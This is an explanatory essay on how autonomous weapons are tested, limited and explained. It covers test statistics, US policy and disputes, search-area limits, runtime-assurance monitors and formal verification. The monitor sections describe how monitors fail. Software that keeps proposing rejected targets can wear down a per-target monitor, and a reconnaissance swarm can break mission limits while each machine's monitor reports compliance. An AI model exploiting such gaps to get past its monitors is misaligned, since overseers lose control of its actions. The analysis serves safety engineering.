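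These figures are old, and larger models trained on far more varied pictures have since narrowed both gaps. The figures also come from tests on everyday objects such as chairs and teapots, not military targets such as tanks, and armed forces seldom publish such results for their own software. The figures are therefore better evidence that a good test score can mislead than of how badly a current weapon would perform.

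Strictly speaking, distribution shift only affects systems that learned from data, but simpler weapons can also end up operating in conditions they weren't designed for. The Patriot's designers wrote criteria to cover missiles from anywhere in the world, and the battery applied them in a corridor crowded with friendly aircraft. Mines laid across a front line may still be there when farmers return to the land.

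### Deception and learning in use

An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Decoys, camouflage and false signals work because a weapon responds to sensor readings, not to the object itself. Even mines are vulnerable, since clearance teams set them off with heavy rollers that imitate the weight of a vehicle. A learned classifier will also sometimes label an image differently after changes a person would barely notice.

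Deception is more troublesome than bad weather because it is deliberate. A weapon that fails in one unusual situation in a thousand may fail rarely in peacetime trials, but an enemy who discovers that situation will try to reproduce it every time.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses the philosophy of knowledge to describe what a deceived system lacks. In one example, a soldier in a tank receives a usually reliable data feed about the area around a target building. The enemy has secretly replaced the feed with a false one, which reports, correctly but by coincidence, that civilians are walking past. The soldier's belief is true and apparently justified, but the soldier would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. Devitt borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's "tracking" condition, which says that a person knows something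 only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different.

A classifier can score well on a test by giving right answers for an irrelevant reason. To check whether it meets the tracking condition, testers can change one fact at a time, for example by replacing the tank with a lorry on the same dirt track. If the answer stays the same, the classifier was not responding to the tank.

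Some software could also keep learning after it enters service. Each new set of examples would change its internal numbers, so the program in use would no longer be the one that testers examined. Successful trials of the earlier version would support confidence in the updated one only to the extent that the two behave alike, and checking that would require more trials. An enemy might also influence what the system learns. Neither a mine nor a Harpy has this problem, and designers can avoid it by locking the software before use. Many people want states to require this, among other restrictions.

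| Cause | Mine | Harpy | Weapon with a learned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surroundings trigger the weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complex task | Hardly | Somewhat | Often |
| Reliance on features nobody specified | No | No | Yes |
| Conditions differ from those of design and testing | Yes, in a simple form | Yes, in a simple form | Yes, often severely |
| Deception by an enemy | Yes | Yes | Yes, in more ways |
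| Interaction with other systems | Rarely | If connected to them | If connected to them |
| Learning that continues in use | No | No | Only if designers allow it |

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers run *n* trials of a weapon and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

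(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate. If the rate were higher, they would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. To lower the bound to one failure in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take a firing range running ten realistic trials a day more than eight years.

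One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need roughly 475 trials instead of 300 to support the same 1 per cent bound. If the engineers then correct the fault, they have a new program, and the earlier trials count as evidence about it only if the correction changed nothing else.

Simulation makes 30,000 trials feasible, but simulated trials show how the software behaves in the simulator, and someone still has to establish that the simulator resembles the battlefield. Physical trials can be unrepresentative too. If testers fly a weapon 300 times against the same vehicle, in the same desert and at the same hour, they learn a lot about one situation and very little about others. The rule of three applies to a weapon's use in war only if the trials are a representative sample of that use.

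Testers can also look for faults instead of estimating a rate. They choose difficult or strange situations, which are not representative, so 3/*n* no longer applies to actual use, but one well-chosen trial may reveal more than thousands of ordinary ones. A single exercise in which a friendly aircraft descended towards a Patriot battery with its transponder switched off might have exposed the problem that killed the Tornado's crew. Somebody would have had to think of that situation, though, and a more complex weapon has more such situations to anticipate.

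### The conditions nobody tested

The effect of untested conditions on the overall failure rate is easy to calculate if one assumes some figures. Let *a* be the failure rate in conditions like those of the tests, *b* the rate in other conditions, and *q* the proportion of use that takes place in those other conditions. The overall rate is

(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*

Suppose a weapon fails 0.1 per cent of the time in tested conditions and 20 per cent of the time in untested ones, which make up 2 per cent of its use. The overall failure rate is 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 20, or about 0.5 per cent, which is five times the rate measured in testing. Four-fifths of the failures happen in the untested conditions.

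More testing in the same conditions barely helps. If engineers halved the failure rate in those conditions to 0.05 per cent, the overall rate would fall only from about 0.50 to 0.45 per cent. It would help much more to identify the untested conditions, and then either improve the software to handle them or set operating limits that keep the weapon out of them.

The figure of 2 per cent also depends on the conditions in which the weapon is used. If an enemy learned which conditions cause failures and created them in 20 per cent of uses, the overall rate in this example would rise to about 4 per cent, forty times the tested rate. No one can estimate *q* from the test results, because it depends on where commanders send the weapon and what the enemy does.

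Even if a weapon never failed, its effects would still be unpredictable where they depend on its surroundings. An army could test a mine's pressure plate 30,000 times without a failure and still not know who will step on it.

### What the Pentagon requires of testers

The United States has a detailed public policy on testing these weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and realistic trials, both during development and under operational conditions. Together with training and doctrine, these must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will:

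- function as anticipated in realistic environments, against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures;
- complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask for more input;
- be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The directive deals with several of the causes described above. Testers have to consider deception as well as ordinary use. They must test any changes made after the first round of operational trials, and officials must watch for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more tests. A weapon that needed approval from senior officials needs it again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Requiring new approval is a sensible response to distribution shift, but it only works if someone notices the shift.

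The directive doesn't define "sufficient confidence" with a number. It makes one of the department's under secretaries responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A single number for all weapons would make little sense, because missing an incoming rocket and attacking a bus are very different failures. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the department would accept 300 trials without a failure or require 30,000.

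The directive does not apply to mines. It also exempts some supervised weapons from senior approval, including those that defend bases and ships against fast or massed attacks, though they must still be tested. The exemption is understandable, because such weapons have a long record and a narrow task. But the Patriot cases suggest that a long record in one setting does not always predict how a weapon will perform in another.

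The directive is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year. That deadline fell in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted. A new version could change the requirements described here.

The memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable and robust, and its definitions match the distinction between *a* and *b*. It defines reliability as the ability to perform without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Robustness is much harder to demonstrate. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and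 it called for a national-security AI test range if Congress provides the money.

People disagree about whether it will weaken testing. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He pointed to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and added that adversaries might trigger accidents with hastily fielded weapons so that host countries would restrict American forces.

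Michael Horowitz, a former official who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". He is right about the memorandum's wording, which treats testing as a duty. Gallego worries about what happens when fulfilling that duty would mean missing a deadline, which can't be determined from the wording.

Congress has meanwhile taken more interest. Its defence act for 2026 includes a section on notification when the department waives the directive, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the following year's act that would write the reviews and testing criteria into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the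 draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records would be valuable because they come from actual use, including conditions nobody thought to test. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The Senate draft relies heavily on the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees trials independently of the people who develop and buy the weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, it also oversees standards for realistic trials and approves test plans for major programmes.

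In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office from 94 to 46. The number of civilians fell from 82 to 30, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cuts by citing an internal review, which had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to the troops.

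The office's budget has fallen too. A letter about the cuts from Senator Warren's office (2026) cited a June 2025 news report that the budget would shrink by 80 per cent. Liang writes that the Pentagon's latest budget request reduced the office's funding by two-thirds.

Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the reorganisation could speed up the fielding of weapons but might remove critical independent oversight (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*). The GAO, Congress's audit office, later found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing of 173 weapon systems.

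Those systems include every kind of major weapon, and few of them are autonomous. A smaller oversight office also doesn't necessarily mean fewer trials, because the armed services carry out the trials themselves. But the services may lose an outsider with the time to ask whether the trials resembled the war the weapon is meant for. In the illustrative calculation above, the tested failure rate was accurate, but it would have been a mistake to assume that it applied everywhere. Managers of a programme that is behind schedule have little reason to look for that kind of mistake.

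### Are frontier models reliable enough?

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a public quarrel over the reliability of frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and they can work with text, pictures and computer code. They are harder to test than a Harpy, which contains no such model, because they accept almost any input and can attempt almost any task. Testers therefore cannot come close to listing the conditions in which people might use them.

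Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that such systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". (The Trump administration uses "Department of War" for the Department of Defense.) Amodei did not oppose these weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical for national defence, but he argued that they needed safeguards that did not yet exist. Without proper oversight, he wrote, they could not match the judgement that professional troops show every day. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, but he said the department had not accepted.

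Other developers took a similar view of the technology, though not of the contract. *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that AI companies do not oppose lethal autonomous weapons altogether and "just think they're not ready yet". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named human responsibility for the use of force as one of the company's most important safety principles. But he also reportedly told staff that OpenAI does not get to make operational decisions about how the Pentagon uses its technology.

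Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let it use the company's AI for "any lawful purpose". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, responded to Amodei's statement by calling him a liar who wanted to control the armed forces personally. In remarks quoted by SecurityWeek, Michael said that during three months of negotiations he had presented Anthropic with scenarios such as a Chinese hypersonic missile or a swarm of drones, and the company had offered an exception for each. He thought this could not work because, he said, "I can't predict for the next 20 years" everything the military might use AI for.

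Michael's argument about who should decide is reasonable, because a military that has to ask a supplier's permission for each new use has given the supplier some control over its operations. But it is not an answer to the claim that the models fail too often. Amodei did not publish a failure rate or say what rate would be low enough, so readers had to rely on the company's knowledge of its own product. His judgement also concerned the models of February 2026, so later models need new evidence.

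Even under a contract that permits every lawful use, the 2023 directive would require the department to have sufficient confidence from realistic trials before it fielded a weapon that used the model. But Michael wants a broad contract to allow for uses that nobody has thought of yet, and that confidence is harder to obtain for such uses because testers cannot design realistic trials for them in advance. Testers would have to start again whenever a commander proposed a substantially different use.

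## Can limits on time, place and target make the results predictable?

If testers cannot cover every condition a weapon might meet, its users can limit the conditions in which it operates. This is the designers' main answer to the conflict between autonomy and predictability. They let the weapon make each choice but restrict its options, so the crew can foresee the whole range of possible results but not which one will occur.

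The ICRC reaches the same conclusion on legal grounds. It argues in its position paper that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand whether every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. They can do that only if strict limits keep the number of possible strikes small.

### A search box in numbers

Suppose a crew launches a radar-hunting munition over a box of 20 square kilometres. The box also contains civilian transmitters, such as the navigation radars of fishing boats, at an average of 0.2 per square kilometre. Each has a 2 per cent chance of resembling the stored signature closely enough to set off a dive. (These figures are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.) The expected number of false matches is

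density × area × chance of a false match = 0.2 × 20 × 0.02 = 0.08

If the transmitters are scattered randomly and independently, the number of false matches follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of at least one false match is then 1 − e^(−0.08), or about 7.7 per cent. Halving the box halves the expected number to 0.04 and reduces the chance to about 3.9 per cent.

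The calculation assumes that the 2 per cent covers the munition's whole flight, not each pass over a transmitter, that one false match does not make another more likely, and that the munition stays inside its box. It slightly overestimates the chance of hitting a civilian transmitter, because the munition has only one warhead and might use it on an enemy radar first.

The density is the most fragile assumption. If the crew relied on a winter survey and the fishing season has since raised the true density to 2 transmitters per square kilometre, the chance of a false match in the full box is about 55 per cent. A crew that had halved the box and believed the risk to be 3.9 per cent would actually face a risk of 33 per cent, even though the munition worked exactly as it did in testing.

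| Situation | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Original box of 20 km² | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| Box halved | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| Original box, but a stricter signature with a 0.5% chance of a false match | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Original box, true density ten times the estimate | 0.8 | 55% |
| Box halved, true density ten times the estimate | 0.4 | 33% |

Which part of the box the crew remove can matter more than how much they remove. If three of the four expected transmitters are in a harbour that takes up a quarter of the box, removing the harbour lowers the chance of a false match to about 2 per cent. Halving the box at random would lower it less and remove twice as much of the search area.

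### Target, area and duration

Limiting the type of target reduces the chance of a false match, as the stricter signature does in the table. But a stricter signature also misses more enemy radars, such as those whose signals have drifted with age.

The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships, tanks and military radars, because their legal status rarely changes between launch and strike. It contrasts a weapon that recognises a type of military submarine with one that recognises the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first weapon, but civilians fleeing in trucks of the same shape may trigger the second. A better camera would not prevent this, because the difference lies in who is using the trucks.

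Limiting the area reduces the number of things the weapon can encounter. It also makes the estimate of density easier to check, since a reconnaissance team can examine 20 square kilometres much more closely than 2,000.

A limit on duration matters because people and objects move. Suppose two more civilian transmitters enter the original box every hour. In one hour the munition would encounter six on average, and the chance of a false match would be about 11 per cent. In nine hours, about as long as a Harpy can search, it would encounter 22, and the chance would be about 36 per cent.

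Existing weapons vary widely in how long they stay active. A speaker at an expert meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) said that some naval mines shut down after a maximum number of weeks, while others stay active for as long as the battery lasts.

### The number of strikes

A cap on the number of strikes limits the worst case. A munition with one warhead can make only one mistake, but an automatic gun with a full magazine could repeat the same mistake until somebody stopped it.

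The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions contains a version of this limit. It bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, but exempts some that carry fewer than ten. Among other conditions, each bomb must be able to detect and engage a single target object, and must have electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself.

Counting becomes harder when several weapons operate together. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026), a paper on reconnaissance robots, describes a group that breaks a mission limit even though each machine stays within its own limits and its monitor reports compliance. Similarly, ten armed aircraft permitted one strike each could make ten strikes on a mission whose commander wanted at most three. Preventing this requires a count for the whole group, which depends on communications that an enemy may be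 jamming.

The ten munitions' mistakes would also probably be correlated. If they all carry the same stored signature, a fishing boat that attracts one is likely to attract the rest.

### Keeping civilians out and switching the weapon off

The calculations so far cover only false matches, but a munition that correctly identifies an enemy radar can still kill civilians nearby. Restricting the weapon to places without civilians addresses both dangers, so it is the most powerful of the limits.

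Keeping civilians out of the area is the hardest limit to enforce. A munition can check its position against a map and its flight time against a clock, but it usually has no sensor that can detect whether civilians are present. People have to make sure the area is clear, then keep it clear with fences, patrols or warnings. According to the ICRC, armed forces use most of today's autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or where they have taken steps to keep civilians out.

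The history of landmines shows how such limits can fail. In 1996 states adopted rules that required armed forces to fence and monitor minefields and limited how long mines could stay active. The rules were sensible, but they depended on armies maintaining fences during a war. A large majority of states soon decided that the rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 they agreed to ban them.

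A means of deactivating the weapon limits how long it can follow a mistaken plan. As early as 1907, a treaty required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users had lost control of them. The ICRC wants users to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. Where that is impossible, it wants a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon, with a second one as a backup. If each mechanism fails once in 100 uses, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 uses. A shared fault, such as a fault in a timer that controls both, would make them fail together much more often.

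### Freezing what the weapon has learned

Limits set at launch do little to make the results predictable if the software can change them in flight. Participants in the ICRC's 2016 meeting heard about research into target-recognition software that would learn new targets in real time and add them to the weapon's library. A crew that launched such a weapon would know its target profile only as it was at launch.

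The strictest solution is to lock all the learned numbers before launch. A more permissive one lets the software keep learning, but not in ways that alter the mission's targets, area or duration. One speaker at the meeting suggested letting a system adapt in some functions while strictly limiting it in others, but pointed out that a ground robot with tight restrictions on what it could attack and complete freedom in how it got there could do a lot of damage by driving through a village. Designers therefore have to consider which functions can harm somebody, and there may be more than they first think.

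Locked software is easy to check because an engineer can compute a digital fingerprint of the file that holds the learned numbers, and any later change to the file will produce a different fingerprint. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal scheme along these lines, in which a register records the state of each system's model and the weapons review applies only to that state. An unauthorised learning update would be grounds for revoking the approval. A weapon could still operate with altered software until inspectors discovered the update at the next check. The paper uses a search-and-rescue drone as its military example and leaves lethal weapons to a later one.

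Freezing the software has a military drawback. If the enemy introduces a new kind of decoy, every frozen munition will keep misidentifying it as a target until engineers have retrained the software, tested it and had it reviewed again. Freezing also gives no protection from distribution shift, because the surroundings keep changing.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Another advantage of limits on position, height and time is that a very simple program can check them. Engineers use this in runtime assurance, which means supervising a system while it operates and overriding it when it is about to break a limit.

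*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the classic three-part design. A high-performance controller, perhaps a neural network, normally runs the system, although nobody has shown that it is safe. A simple safe controller can do little more than stop or stabilise the system. A monitor switches from the first to the second when it detects danger. On a loitering munition, the high-performance controller would search for targets while the monitor compared the aircraft's position, flight time and number of strikes with the limits. If the aircraft started a dive that would end outside the permitted area, the safe controller would abort the dive.

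Air forces already trust a related system with pilots' lives. Many F-16 fighters carry software that takes over and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory web page, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

In a more recent experiment, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested several limits at once. They installed a system called Guardrails on a modified F-16 and flew 14 test scenarios in five flights. Guardrails repeatedly calculates whether a prepared backup manoeuvre could still return the aircraft to normal flight without breaking a limit. As the margin for doing so shrinks, it gradually blends the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands.

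The pilot tried to break the limits. In one test the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and in others it had to stay on one side of a geofence, a boundary defined by map coordinates. The aircraft stayed within these limits throughout, even when the pilot rolled hard towards the forbidden airspace.

It did exceed its limit on acceleration by fractions of a *g*. Singletary and colleagues traced this to their simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. They could have added a safety margin, but Guardrails was already cautious and began to intervene quite far above the minimum height. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call the limited performance of safety monitors "a major bottleneck" for such designs. A monitor has to be simple enough to verify, and a simple monitor often has to stop actions that would have been safe.

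### When the monitor's guarantee holds

This design is attractive because its safety argument concerns only the monitor, so engineers could replace the neural network behind it every month without redoing the argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this is true. The complex software must be unable to bypass the monitor, and there must be a fallback that has separately been shown to be safe. Providing one is not trivial for a munition, because an aircraft that breaks off its attack over a town must still land or crash somewhere.

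The monitor must also limit the total risk from all the actions it permits. Suppose it checks proposed targets one at a time and wrongly approves 5 per cent of the bad ones. If the software proposes ten bad targets in turn, and the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor approves at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With fifty, it is about 92 per cent. This can happen without malicious software, because planning programs commonly propose another option after each rejection.

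This is a serious problem for a monitor that has to determine whether an object is a tank, but not for one that checks a geofence, because that monitor can calculate exactly which positions are inside the fence.

### Proving that a weapon stays within its limits

Formal verification aims to give a stronger guarantee than testing. Engineers write a requirement in mathematical form, build a model of the system, and prove that the model satisfies the requirement in every case the model allows. Three hundred successful trials show only that a munition stayed inside its permitted area in those trials, whereas a proof can show that it will never arm its warhead outside that area, provided the model is right.

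Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that researchers have used this approach to verify neural networks of realistic size for control and perception, and to prove safety properties of an emergency braking system together with a model of the vehicle. Large general-purpose models are much harder to verify, so Zheng and colleagues recommend restricting what such a model can do and verifying the parts around it.

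Even a mathematically correct proof of this kind applies only while its assumptions hold. If the proof assumes that the navigation system is accurate to within ten metres, and the enemy transmits false satellite signals, the munition may leave its box while its monitor registers that it is still inside.

Cameras make the modelling harder. The method in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) requires a model of the scene and how it changes, even though the controller itself uses only camera images. Such a model is feasible in a simulator, but nobody has a complete model of a battlefield.

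### Why "never strike a civilian" is different

A requirement has to refer to things the system can measure. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that geofences and speed limits are easier to specify than the intent behind a new instruction. A system can check "never dive outside these coordinates" by comparing its position with a boundary, but "never strike a civilian" depends on a concept that no sensor measures. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, adds more generally that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because such properties usually have no mathematical form.

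Engineers could try to define a civilian by training a classifier on examples. They could then prove that the weapon never fires when the classifier's output is "civilian". This property is useful, but it does not protect civilians whom the classifier labels as soldiers. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes the underlying problem: if people could say exactly what a correct answer was, they would probably not need a neural network to produce it.

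The law makes the definition even harder, because a person's status can depend on intent. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for private profit remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses that protection during the theft, even though the two look the same to a camera. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate.

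Wan and colleagues proved a theorem that shows how much this matters. Consider two situations that call for different decisions, such as a radar on an empty hill and an identical radar with a family in the hut beside it. Let α be the chance that the monitor permits the strike when the family is there, and β the chance that it blocks the strike when the hill is empty. Let δ measure how well the sensors can tell the situations apart, from 0 if their readings are statistically identical to 1 if the readings never overlap. Then, for any monitor,

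α + β + δ ≥ 1

A radio seeker receives the same signal in both cases, so δ is 0. If the monitor permits 90 per cent of the strikes on empty hills, β is 0.1, and it must also permit at least 90 per cent of the strikes that would kill the family, because it has to treat identical readings in the same way. If a camera raised δ to 0.6, the monitor could in principle permit only 30 per cent of the strikes that would kill the family, but no programming could reduce that share further without blocking more of the legitimate strikes.

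Safe operation is still possible under the theorem because, as Wan and colleagues point out, designers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance. If soldiers have checked that nobody lives in the search area, and keep people out of it, the monitor never has to tell the two hills apart, which its sensors cannot do. This operating limit works only as long as the soldiers are right, and they have to predict some things, such as whether a shepherd will walk up the hill in the next ten minutes. Zheng and colleagues list future behaviour among the things a monitor may be unable to check during operation.

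### Do the limits defeat the purpose?

Armed forces have several reasons for wanting these weapons to act autonomously. Speakers at the ICRC's 2016 meeting mentioned faster decisions, operations where the enemy is jamming communications, and fewer human operators. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, also identify speed and the ability to work without communications as advantages. Critics of strict limits can argue that a weapon confined to a small, empty and well-surveyed area for half an hour has few of these advantages, and that a crew who know the area that well could find the target themselves.

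In the munition example, a time limit that removes most of the risk of a false match can also remove most of the chance of finding the enemy radar. Suppose the radar transmits at random moments, on average once every three hours. The chance that it transmits during the search is about 28 per cent if the search lasts one hour and about 95 per cent if it lasts nine. With civilian transmitters arriving at the rate assumed earlier, the longer search raises the chance of a false match from about 11 to 36 per cent.

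The crew could recover some predictability by sending several munitions in sequence and checking the area again before each launch. The total search time might be the same, but people would have updated the information every hour. This would use more munitions, or require an aircraft that can return to base, and it would not work if the crew could not check the area.

Defenders of limits usually reply that very useful autonomous weapons already work within narrow ones. The ICRC's meeting discussed three:

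- **C-RAM** shoots down rockets, shells and mortar rounds fired at military bases. Its computer receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and uses them to work out the zones in which it may fire. A commander switches it on for limited periods and can stop it at any time, and its rounds destroy themselves if they miss.
- **Trophy** protects armoured vehicles from rockets and missiles. Crews normally switch it on for the length of a journey, but it fires only if its computer calculates that the incoming weapon will hit the vehicle.
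- **Iron Dome**, an Israeli system, intercepts short-range rockets. A speaker put its success rate at almost 90 per cent, although it had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats.

In 2016, the speakers on C-RAM and Trophy said that there had been no reports of civilian casualties, in C-RAM's case over 11 years. An absence of reports is weaker evidence than an investigation. Even so, the three systems show that an autonomous weapon can be useful under tight limits.

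Defensive systems like the Phalanx need autonomy to react quickly rather than to search, and the threat comes to them, so tight limits barely reduce their usefulness. Such limits work less well for weapons that have to search. A mobile radar may be anywhere in a large region and may stay silent for hours, so any cut in the area or time allowed for the search makes the weapon more likely to miss it.

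How much these limits reduce a searching weapon's usefulness also depends on where it searches. A navy hunting warships in an empty stretch of ocean can allow a large area and a long flight, because there is little else to hit. An army hunting lorries around a city would need limits so tight that the weapon might hardly be worth launching. In a 2019 summary for the GGE, the ICRC doubted that autonomous weapons could be used lawfully except in "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". The objection that limits make the weapon less useful is therefore correct for the army near the city, but it is hardly an argument against the limits, because a commander who wants a wide search because the lorries' location is uncertain also cannot say who will be near them.

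## Can an explanation of a choice replace a prediction of it?

A commander who sends a weapon to find and attack lorries near a city cannot foresee which lorry it will strike or who will be beside it. Some people would accept an explanation of the weapon's choice instead of a prediction. Whether that is a good substitute depends largely on when the explanation comes.

### Two demands, four combinations

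In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel treats predictability and understandability as separate requirements. A system can meet both, only one, or neither. "Predictable" here means that the system's outcomes can be anticipated.

| | People understand why it acts | People do not understand why it acts |
|---|---|---|
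| **Predictable** | A Harpy over an area with a single radar, which transmits every night | A learned classifier that has picked out one type of warship in thousands of trials, used in the same empty sea |
| **Unpredictable** | A landmine, or a Harpy over a busy coast | A learned classifier that hunts lorries in a city where nobody has tested it |

Wood quotes Holland Michel's example of unpredictability, a reliable drone that maps a network of tunnels. Its operators can't list its actions in advance because they don't know what it will find inside. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into a tunnel, and that what matters is whether people can predict what the drone will do in each situation it might meet. This is predictability of process. It is probably enough for a drone that only draws maps, but the commander of an armed drone also needs to know who is in the tunnel.

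The warship classifier is predictable but opaque. Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people could reasonably trust the capability and reliability of such a system if it had worked in a great variety of tests, even though nobody could see inside it. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, is less sure. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), he asks whether good test results can justify using a system that may reach right answers for the wrong reasons and may later apply the same reasoning with disastrous results.

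Both are right about different uses of the weapon. If the navy stays in the sea where it ran the trials, they support the prediction and an explanation adds little. If it moves the weapon to another ocean, the trials provide much weaker evidence, but understanding the system lets people extend the prediction beyond the conditions they have tested. Engineers who knew that the classifier relied on the shape of the hull, and not on the colour of the water, would have a reason to expect it to work there too.

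A system can also move from one cell of the table to another. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, point out that predictability and understandability both depend on the users and the surroundings, so neither is static or universally measurable. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that nobody could understand from those that people could understand in principle but don't in practice. For instance, if engineers retrain a model every few weeks, reviewers may still be studying one version when the next replaces it.

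### Before launch

Holland Michel's study treats the periods before, during and after use separately, according to *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, a short summary of it. Before use, people need a working understanding of when the system succeeds and fails. They may have trouble getting this from the system's makers. An expert Puscas (2022) interviewed for *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* said that engineers like to highlight where a system works best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses.

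Wood doubts that explanations given before launch can be much use. The software's choices will depend on conditions nobody knows yet, such as the angle of approach, the temperature and the light. An account of how it would respond to every combination of these would be too long to read, and a shorter one would leave out cases that might matter.

This is a good objection to explaining individual choices in advance, but a general explanation can be much shorter. If a crew launching a radar-hunting munition know that it sometimes mistakes the radars of fishing boats for its target, they will keep harbours out of the search area, though they still need to know where the harbours are. Before launch, then, people use an explanation together with other information to make a prediction, and the explanation does not replace it.

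Wood proposes familiarity as the alternative. A dog's handler can often tell when the dog is about to misbehave without having a theory of how dogs think, and may trust the dog more than an animal psychologist would. Wood therefore wants soldiers to train alongside opaque systems and think of themselves as "handlers" of those systems.

The comparison with a dog handler shows how someone can predict a system without understanding it, but it suits some weapons better than others. A handler spends years with the same dog, whereas a loitering munition explodes the first time it attacks. Its crew can therefore become familiar with it only through simulators and exercises, and a software update may suddenly change its behavior.

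### During the attack

Puscas distinguishes explainability, which concerns what a system has already done, from display transparency, which shows people what it is doing now. Display transparency is usually more useful to an operator. The screen for a munition with a data link might show which transmitter the software has selected, how closely the signal matches the stored signature, what the camera picks up nearby, and how many seconds remain to call off the dive.

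A bad display can be worse than none. On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Puscas blames an overly complex display, which gave the crew the impression that the airliner was descending towards them, and too much trust in the ship's Aegis combat system. The aircraft was climbing, and the ship's computer had recorded its altitude correctly. For altitude, at least, this fits the explanation about the display better than the one about trust, because the crew would have done better to believe the computer's figures.

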